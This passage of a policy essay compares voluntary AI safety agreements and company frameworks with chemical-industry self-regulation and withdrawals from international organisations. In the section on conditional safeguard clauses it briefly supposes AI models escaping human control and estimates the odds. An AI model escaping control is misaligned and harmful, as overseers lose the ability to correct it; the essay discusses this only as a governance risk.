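| December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
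| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum rules for those controls |
| January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

This is some evidence that shallow agreements can deepen. Within about nine weeks, the signatories went from general promises to promises with dates that outsiders can check. On 1 January, for example, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor.

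But a company could meet all five deadlines without changing or delaying a single model. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is also weaker than the rest, since in the statement CNA (2026) quotes, the companies only "aim to" hold the board meeting. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, distinguishes de jure depth, which is what members have agreed to do, from de facto depth, which is estimated from their behaviour. The December meeting increased de jure depth, but de facto depth will depend on what the auditors find and what the companies then do.

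The deadline for "minimum internal standards" also shows how the accord differs from Gilligan's solution. The accord is easy to join because it lets members have different terms, but each company sets its own standards. In Gilligan's model, states bargain over the terms, and each accepts a stricter limit in return for stricter limits on the others. Under the accord, xAI gains no say over OpenAI's controls by tightening its own, so wide membership does not by itself make any company more careful. The companies could start to bargain at their regular meetings if they compared their standards there and asked each other for changes.

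### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers. The meeting produced the Paris call for AI safety and security. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the signatories as:

- the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
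- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- the civil society organisations LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri

The call covers more than the White House accord. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers of advanced models promise to disclose their systems' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, build in ways to stop them and strengthen internal oversight. Signatories will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promise to improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, and policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale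 harm.

If OpenAI and Mistral published results in the same format in a public repository, customers and rival developers could compare them. The accord's auditors may not make this possible, because their reports to a board committee may never leave the company. Each developer might still decide which results are too sensitive to publish, and those would often include the most alarming ones.

BetaKit reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Nvidia and xAI are not on the list of signatories either. Several governments, including those of Britain and Sierra Leone, took part but did not sign, and the US treasury secretary also attended. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that no official representative of the European Union took part.

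Japan's position is less clear. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* names Japan as an early endorser, but NTV's list, from the Canadian prime minister's office, does not include it. Libnanews (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her second point is an argument for the kind of flexibility that Gilligan's model allows.

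Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord, while Microsoft and seven smaller companies signed only the call. This fits the idea that demanding terms deter members, because the call requires more disclosure and attracted fewer of the largest developers. But the hosts also differed. American companies have more to gain from pleasing their own president than France's, and their government had not signed the Paris text. Two agreements are too few to separate the effect of the terms from that of the hosts.

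The call is also weaker than the accord in that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the statement contained what was needed but would not work without regulators to follow it up. Downs and colleagues would expect the same of any part of the call that places a heavy burden on developers. Less burdensome parts, such as describing a model's known limits, could well succeed without a regulator.

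### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI executives and others to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could support a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential talks on the text. It launched the resulting Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the principles are not intended to prescribe a regulatory system.

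Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch, according to The National. The companies had helped to draft the principles, but none formally signed them. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that royal sources treated their work on the draft and their presence at the reception as signs of voluntary support. Without signatures, it is hard even to count the members. The reports did not name Meta or xAI among the companies at the launch, but that does not mean either company refused to support the principles.

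The ten principles are demanding. Decisions to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, must remain genuine human decisions. Developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms in proportion to their role. A company that applied these principles strictly might have to give up some military or medical products. But companies have no duty to report how they apply them, so even an ambitious principle can have no effect on what companies do.

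The document leaves some of the hardest questions to governments. It states that red lines on biological weapons, self-copying AI and attacks on critical systems should rest on international agreement. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a global agreement on AI.

### Declarations by governments

Governments have found it easier to agree that AI is dangerous than to agree on what to do about it. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China and the European Union joined a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), 28 countries joined. None of them had much reason to refuse the terms, which were to cooperate on research and keep meeting.

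The statement from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 had more signatories but lost the United States and Britain, which refused to sign. A list from Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) contains 58 countries, including China and India, together with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The statement called for AI that is open, inclusive and ethical, and for stronger coordination of its governance.

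The two governments raised opposite objections. At the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. The British government complained that the text did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or adequately address national security. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) suggests that Britain mainly wanted to stay close to Washington. But if the stated reasons were sincere, no single change would have satisfied both governments, because firmer terms might have won over Britain while making the text even less attractive to the United States. Weakening an agreement to gain some members can therefore lose others who wanted it to do more.

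The New Delhi Declaration of 2026 emphasised "industry-led voluntary measures", wording that MeriTalk observes fits the Trump administration's position. In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement, far fewer than had signed in Paris the year before.

### The governments' evaluation network

Alongside these declarations, a smaller group of governments has worked on how to test models. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that it has refocused on the science of evaluation. Whatever the reason for the new name, dropping "safety"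 made the network easier to reconcile with American policy, and the United States remained a member despite having rejected the Paris statement.

Members have also tested models together, starting with Meta's Llama 3.1 in November 2024. Later exercises covered safeguards in ten languages and the behaviour of AI agents. Members ran these exercises mainly to improve their testing methods, not to decide whether a model was safe to release.

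In 2025 members met in San Diego and exchanged views with researchers and companies. According to UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, they agreed that evaluators should decide beforehand what they want to find out, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Evaluators should also state how uncertain the results are, check records of the model's behaviour for errors and report each evaluation separately. They should choose deliberately between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, since the results can differ greatly. Tests should cover several languages because safeguards may work better in some than in others.

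The questions they left open are more likely to divide developers:

- Should every evaluation start from a theory of how the model could cause harm?
- Which tests should come first when money and staff are short?
- How much can evaluators publish without helping someone to reproduce a dangerous capability?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test a whole AI system, with its tools and software, rather than the model alone?

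The agreement therefore covers how to run and report a test, but not what score is dangerous or what a developer must do about it. Even the role of threats remains unsettled. Signatories of the Paris call intend to build on the network's work and have promised to publish results in a standard format, but participants in San Diego could not agree on how much freedom a report template should allow.

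Although small, the network is not deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, because its members have not promised to act on any result. It has avoided questions that would require a government or company to give something up. Avoiding them may be the best way for technical staff to make progress, and better methods would be useful to any future agreement that set limits.

| | Signatories or members | Main duties | Deadlines | Verification | Penalties |
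|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperate on research into risks | Further summits only | None | None |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Support broad aims for AI | None | None | None |
| Evaluation network, since 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Improve and share testing methods | None binding | Joint tests of methods | None |
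| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | Controls, internal team, auditor, board committee | 31 December and 31 January; none for finishing an audit | An auditor hired by the company | None |
| Paris call, 2026 | Six countries, ten companies, four civil society groups | Disclose risks, allow outside tests, share warnings | None announced | Independent experts; public repository planned | None |
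| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | No formal signatories | Follow ten principles | None | None | None |

None of these arrangements has penalties, so comparing them cannot test Downs and colleagues' claim that penalties make deeper agreements possible. Arrangements with fewer members also do not consistently have stronger terms. The Dumfries House Principles have the weakest terms and no formal members, while the network is fairly small and requires little.

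The accord sets dates for six major developers but has no common test. The network has agreed methods that could help fill this gap, though it has no power over any company. If the auditors that the companies hire by 31 December all followed the network's reporting practices, their findings would at least be easier to compare. People outside a company could then more easily spot unusually lax internal standards, provided they could read the report.

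## Members that do not keep the standard

The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Some may want to find their own mistakes, while others may mainly want to look responsible. A voluntary body that cannot tell these members apart faces two problems, which economists call adverse selection and moral hazard. In adverse selection, poor performers join because they gain most from the group's reputation. In moral hazard, members make less effort after joining because membership shields them from criticism.

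Suppose membership in a safety body brings $10 million in extra sales to a developer with a poor safety record, and $4 million to a careful one whose customers already trust it. The fee is $1 million. If nobody checks whether members keep the standard, both join, and the careless developer gains $9 million while the careful one gains $3 million. Now suppose the body does check, and the careless developer would have to spend $12 million to pass. It would lose $3 million by joining, so it stays out, while the careful developer still gains $3 million.

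Without checks, the careful developer may become less careful too. After a year as a member, it may notice that customers trust it just as much whether or not it runs its most expensive tests.

### Responsible Care

The best evidence on both problems comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls suggested that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt.

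The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required companies to have procedures for reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but in the programme's first decade it never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

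Some scholars expected the codes to work without sanctions. Leading companies could embarrass the laggards at meetings, the codes could change what managers regarded as normal, and members could teach one another cheap ways to cut waste. Others expected companies to adopt the codes but do little to follow them.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested these predictions with emissions data that US law requires factories to report. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest served as the comparison group. King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount they predicted for a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

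The study found adverse selection. Companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to belong, as were companies in dirtier branches of the industry. Large, well-known companies were also more likely to belong. About 9% of the companies were members in 1990. In the study's model, a company with a 9% chance of belonging would have had about a 12% chance if its relative emissions had been one standard deviation higher, and about a 20% chance if its branches of the industry had been one standard deviation dirtier.

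The evidence of moral hazard is weaker. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies changed status, so this test could easily have missed a real effect, but neither test showed any sign that membership helped.

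The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more honestly from the start and so appeared dirtier than they were.

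King and Lenox also suggest why the programme failed to change its members. Fishermen who overfish deplete the stock they depend on, whereas a chemical company's pollution harms other chemical companies mainly by damaging the industry's reputation. A trade association can protect that reputation by changing what the public believes without changing what its members emit. AI developers are in a similar position, except where a disaster would harm them directly.

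### A better comparison

King and Lenox's main comparison is weak because companies may have joined when their pollution was unusually hard to reduce, in which case they would have improved slowly even without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by using factors that made a company more likely to join but should not have directly affected pollution at the plant they were studying.

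One of these influences was the situation at the company's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work, but that pressure does not itself reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The method would fail if companies readily copied cleaner technology from one plant to another.

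The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of that decline.

The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee, but only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the later version of the paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

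Other programmes have attracted better members than Responsible Care. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a study by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply. With only four programmes, something other than expulsion may have made the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect from the $12 million example.

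Lenox adds that a clean company may harm its reputation by joining a programme full of dirty ones. If clean companies stay away, the average member gets worse and membership becomes a poorer sign of quality.

### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies, again between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. For accidents that involved process safety or violations of the programme's codes, the reduction was 86%.

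A second method, which paired members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% of the same starting rate. Even this would have saved an estimated $180 million a year.

A company's own interests may explain why members prevented accidents but did not cut pollution. An explosion can kill a company's workers and stop its production, while people outside the plant bear most of the harm from its routine emissions. Members therefore had a reason to use what they learned about preventing explosions even if nobody checked. By analogy, AI developers may follow a shared standard more closely when it protects their models from theft than when it protects the public from a virus.

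### What certification changed

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation might need "informed outsiders" to check on members and penalise them. The association had begun to move in that direction by 2002. Terry Yosie, speaking for the association in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), responded to Lenox's findings by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member had to be certified by an outside auditor.

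Two studies compared changes at members' plants after 2005 with changes at other plants over the same years, and neither found a clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

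These results are disappointing for anyone who expects the White House accord's auditors to make models safer, although certification may have brought a small improvement that the data were too noisy to show. The original codes specified procedures rather than results. If the auditors checked only that a company had the right procedures, a plant could pass without reducing its emissions. An AI auditor who confirms only that a developer has a safety team could have just as little effect.

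King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes combine impartial evaluation with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and give members a forum for revising the rules.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, presents its current record as a success in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), reporting that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, this does not show that the programme caused the fall. In the 1990s, emissions fell across the industry, and members did no better than non-members.

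### What the Seoul signatories published

Scholars could study Responsible Care because the law required large chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to the program. AI developers have no equivalent duty, so most research compares their promises with the documents they publish.

The most detailed promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts four more that joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. The UK government last added signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025,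 days before the deadline, which was the Paris summit.

Twelve of the 20 published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not done so by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, published documents that may not count as frameworks.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks for SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. On each criterion, a framework scored 0% if it did not mention the practice, 50% if it described the practice moderately well and 100% if it met the highest possible standard, with several steps in between. A promise that a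 company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored each area, and two others reviewed all the scores.

| Frontier Model Forum members | Score | Other developers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | G42 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Nvidia | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Magic | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Naver | 10% |
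| Amazon | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The Seoul text requires less, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. Scores also depend on what an assessor chooses to measure. SaferAI rated Meta and Google DeepMind almost equally, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

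Some of the criteria correspond closely to the Seoul terms, and these give a better idea of compliance.

| What signatories promised in Seoul | What the 12 frameworks contained |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept; many relied on words such as "severe" |
| Steps to keep risk below the thresholds | Median of 21% for reducing risk; companies often promised to develop safeguards without specifying them |
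| No development or deployment above the thresholds | Ten of 12 scored at least 50% on how they decide whether to proceed, but most kept discretion over pausing |
| Internal accountability | Median of 20% for governance; seven of 12 scored 0% for internal audit |
| Openness about how they carry out the commitments | Between 0% and 77% for sharing test results |

The frameworks therefore specify who decides on a release more clearly than what result would stop it. Without a clear threshold, a developer can release almost any model and truthfully claim to have followed its framework.

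### Do the careless join first?

So far, AI developers do not show the adverse selection that King and Lenox found. In SaferAI's scores, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum average 24% and the other six companies average 14%.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It scored 16 companies on the commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. The six highest scorers, all with at least 66%, were the six members of the Forum. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, generally scored higher than later signers. Extra time to comply is unlikely to explain this, because the eight that signed in September 2023 also had more than 15 months before the scoring.

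The Forum's conditions for joining may have kept out less careful developers. The Forum has also published guidance partly meant to help companies keep such commitments, so its members may have learned from it.

But both assessments rely largely on what companies have published, whereas King and Lenox measured emissions. If they had scored chemical companies on their written procedures, the members of Responsible Care might well have scored higher than non-members, since the programme required such procedures. A large developer can afford a policy team that writes excellent documents, but those documents do not show how carefully its engineers test a model the week before a launch.

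Moral hazard is even harder to judge. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. These companies may have relaxed once they had the credit for signing, or learned that some of their early promises were unworkable. Few companies publish a list of changes with reasons, so outsiders often cannot tell which happened.

### Promises that depend on rivals

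A developer that keeps expensive safeguards after a rival has dropped them loses customers and may do little for public safety. Some frameworks have therefore allowed a developer to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, had such a clause. Before using it, OpenAI had to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, contained a similar exception, under which the company would also urge the US government to act. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that the company's own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them.

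Critics can reasonably see these clauses as a ready-made excuse. The developer itself decides whether a rival's model is comparable and its safeguards adequate, and it has a commercial reason to decide in its own favour. Honest mistakes would also be common. If a developer watches five rivals and has a 5% chance each quarter of wrongly concluding that a given rival has dropped its safeguards, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

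A developer outside the body can also give members grounds to use the clause. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework when Stelling and colleagues assessed the signatories. If either released a powerful model without safeguards, every developer with such a clause could cite that release, even if all the members of its safety body had kept their promises to one another.

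Stelling and colleagues also found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that standards could weaken collectively as a result. Suppose each developer promises only that its next model will be no more than 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. Eight consecutive releases at that limit would more than double the risk (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14) without any developer breaking its promise.

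But rivals may not believe an unconditional promise, since a developer that kept it might have to hold back for years while they took its customers. A promise to keep safeguards for as long as others do is easier to believe. As in the repeated games described earlier, it also lets rivals know that they cannot gain a lasting advantage by dropping their own safeguards.

The harm from relaxing the safeguards depends on the kind of risk. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan a cyberattack, a second unprotected model of similar ability may add little danger. That argument does not work for models that might escape human control, because each new model adds another chance of escape. If two models each have an independent 2% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 4%. A conditional clause is therefore much easier to defend for safeguards against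 misuse than for safeguards against loss of control.

Some clauses let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival drops its own. A safety body could make these clauses more credible by letting an outside evaluator decide whether the rival has done so, limiting the exception to the threat in question, and ending it once the rival restores its protections. OpenAI's 2025 clause required a public announcement but left the decision to OpenAI.

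Developers can also rewrite these clauses at any time. Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026, after SaferAI finished its assessment, so the 34% score and the exception described above apply to a policy no longer in force.

### Four kinds of non-compliance

A member can depart from a standard by changing its promise openly, keeping it late, interpreting it narrowly or breaking it, and not all of these departures should be treated as cheating.

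| Kind | What the developer does | Example from the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Open revision | Publishes a weaker rule in place of the old one | xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out |
| Late reporting | Publishes what it promised after the deadline | The same final version appeared about six months after the Paris summit |
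| Narrow interpretation | Does something that arguably fits the wording but may miss the purpose | IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices |
| Breach | Does not do what it promised | Six signatories had still published no framework about ten months after the deadline |

The categories overlap. xAI had already published its draft, so it was late only if a draft does not count. METR does not treat IBM's summary as a framework for managing severe risks, which would put IBM closer to breach than to narrow interpretation.

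A developer may also revise its framework openly because its model has already crossed a threshold. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the thresholds in the company's draft framework in tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The final framework, published a month later, no longer included those thresholds. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI removed them because Grok 4 had crossed them or because the company had come to think them poorly chosen. Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI had committed to share its evaluations but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's test results.

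xAI appears often in these examples partly because it published a draft that others could compare with the final text. A company that negotiates its framework in private and publishes only the result leaves no such trail. A safety body that counted visible changes would penalise the more open company, unless it required every member to publish its drafts and explain its revisions.

Each kind of departure also needs a different response. If a member revising its rules had to announce a weaker one 60 days before using it, the others could object or at least prepare. For late reports, a short, fixed grace period would distinguish a busy company from one that never intends to publish. Clearer definitions would leave less room for narrow interpretation, and only a breach clearly calls for a penalty.

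Penalties may encourage developers to keep their commitments, but they can also encourage weaker wording. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company risks a fine if it writes "we will pause" and then carries on, but not if it writes "we may consider pausing".

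The White House accord will soon provide new cases. A signatory that hires its auditor on 10 January is late. One that meets the 31 December deadline but limits the audit to cybersecurity is interpreting the accord narrowly, since the accord also covers biology, chemistry and alignment. A signatory that has hired nobody by the summer and offers no explanation has broken its promise.

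## Leaving, and whether others follow

A company that dislikes what its auditor finds under the White House accord can dispute or ignore the findings, delay its response, or leave the accord. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted leaving a disappointing organisation, which he called exit, with trying to change it from inside, which he called voice. He used loyalty to mean the attachment that makes a member stay and argue when it could leave.

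Exit and voice affect each other. Other members listen more carefully to a complaint from a member that might leave, but a member that can leave without losing anything may never bother to complain. Hirschman also argued that those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the members most likely to have pressed it to improve.

### Exit as a bargaining move

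Most of the evidence on exit concerns states. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) builds on Hirschman and describes exit as brinkmanship. A dissatisfied state usually starts with "voice", which includes debating, voting and making private deals. If that fails, it may leave in the hope that the others will change the rules rather than lose a member.

Leaving also harms the state that leaves. Firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade it, other states are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

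The book covers 198 states and 534 organisations. A later policy brief, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), reports 488 exits since 1914, about a fifth of them suspensions. The 387 voluntary withdrawals up to 2022 amount to three or four a year, with no recent increase. States threaten to leave far more often than they leave, and by some counts they carry out only about 10% of their threats. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended.

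About half of the states that withdraw later return to the same organisation, according to the brief. An earlier study, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), put the share at 40%. Either figure supports the view that exit is often a bargaining move. But returning can take a long time. The study lists six organisations that the United States left and rejoined, after gaps of 5 to 52 years, with a median of 14. An AI developer that stayed away for even two years would release several generations of models in the meantime.

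In 2019 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested what makes states leave, using about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. They followed each state's membership of each organisation year by year and used statistical methods suited to rare events. States were more likely to leave when their preferences diverged from those of other members and when important members had left. Nationalist governments were not clearly more or less likely to leave than other governments in similar political and economic conditions (p-values of 0.7 and 0.8).

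*Nationalism and withdrawals from intergovernmental organizations* (Choi, 2021) repeated the analysis with a measure of each national leader's nationalism and found nationalism to be a key cause of withdrawal. The original measures covered the government, the executive and the opposition. Both results may be right if a nationalist leader matters more than a nationalist party platform. For an AI company, this suggests looking at the chief executive's views as well as the company's published policy.

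The 2026 brief also reports that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than other organisations. That is encouraging for a safety body that wants real powers, but states that dislike enforcement may refuse to join such organisations.

### When one exit leads to another

The 2019 study found that one member's exit makes others more likely to leave, whereas the 2026 brief describes most exits as isolated events. Both can be true because withdrawal is rare. If a state has a 0.1% chance of leaving in a given year and a powerful member's exit triples it, the chance is only 0.3%.

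Countries have left the UN Industrial Development Organization both with and without others following. The United States announced its withdrawal in 1995, which cost the organisation a quarter of its budget. The organisation cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms. Britain then left in 2012, and eight more states followed, from Lithuania that year to Slovakia in 2017. They included Denmark, which had pledged extra money after the American exit.

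A series of departures does not by itself show that members are copying one another, because they may all be responding to the same grievance. After the International Whaling Commission agreed a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, several countries left over the following years. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute these exits to the new policy rather than to any one state's lead.

### When an exit kills an organisation

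The 2024 study tested whether withdrawals shorten an organisation's life. It covered 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, 136 of which died. An organisation counted as dead if it fell below three members, closed its headquarters or held no full meeting for ten years, but not if another body absorbed or replaced it.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used the 485 organisations with full data to estimate how a withdrawal announced in one year affected an organisation's risk of death in the next. They controlled for region, purpose and size, among other things. The table converts their coefficients into multiples of the usual risk. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

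| Withdrawal in the previous year | Risk of death, as a multiple | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each additional member that leaves | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| Each additional 10% of the membership | 1.2 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| A founding member | 5.3 | 1.4 to 19.6 |
| An economically powerful member | Almost 0 | See below |

The first three estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from no effect, so the study found no reliable link between an organization's death and either a single exit or several. But the ranges are wide enough to include a doubling of the risk. An earlier draft by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that the risk rose when a larger share of members left. That result evidently depends on how one sets up the analysis, and it would be unwise to treat mass departures as harmless.

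Of the exits in the table, only a founder's is clearly linked to a higher risk of the organisation dying. The study also found a higher risk when a state left and never returned, but that result was only borderline significant. Even after a founder leaves, most organisations survive the following year, because on average only about 0.7% die in any year. The founder's departure may be a symptom of the organisation's troubles rather than their cause. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, declined to sign its new treaty in 1982, when falling demand and new technology were already pushing down the price of tin. The Council died in 1990, but it might have done so even if they had stayed.

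The estimate for powerful members, a coefficient of −37, is hard to take literally because it implies that their departure almost eliminates an organisation's risk of death. Estimates this extreme usually arise when no organisation in the sample died in the year after such an exit. Over a longer period, 5 of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member did die. One was the International Bauxite Association, a group of aluminium ore producers, which lost Australia, the source of 30% of the world's supply.

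A powerful member's exit can nevertheless help an organisation survive if the remaining members reform it or the leaver had been obstructing them. However, a body can survive by weakening its rules, and for a safety body, preserving the standard matters more than preserving the secretariat. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas measured only whether organisations survived, and they suggest that future research look at what organisations achieve after members leave.

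### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The closest case among rival firms with a shared voluntary standard is the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Its members promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. According to IEEFA, an energy finance research institute, the alliance started in 2021 with 43 banks and had 144 by October 2024. These banks came from 44 countries and held $74 trillion, or 41% of the world's banking assets.

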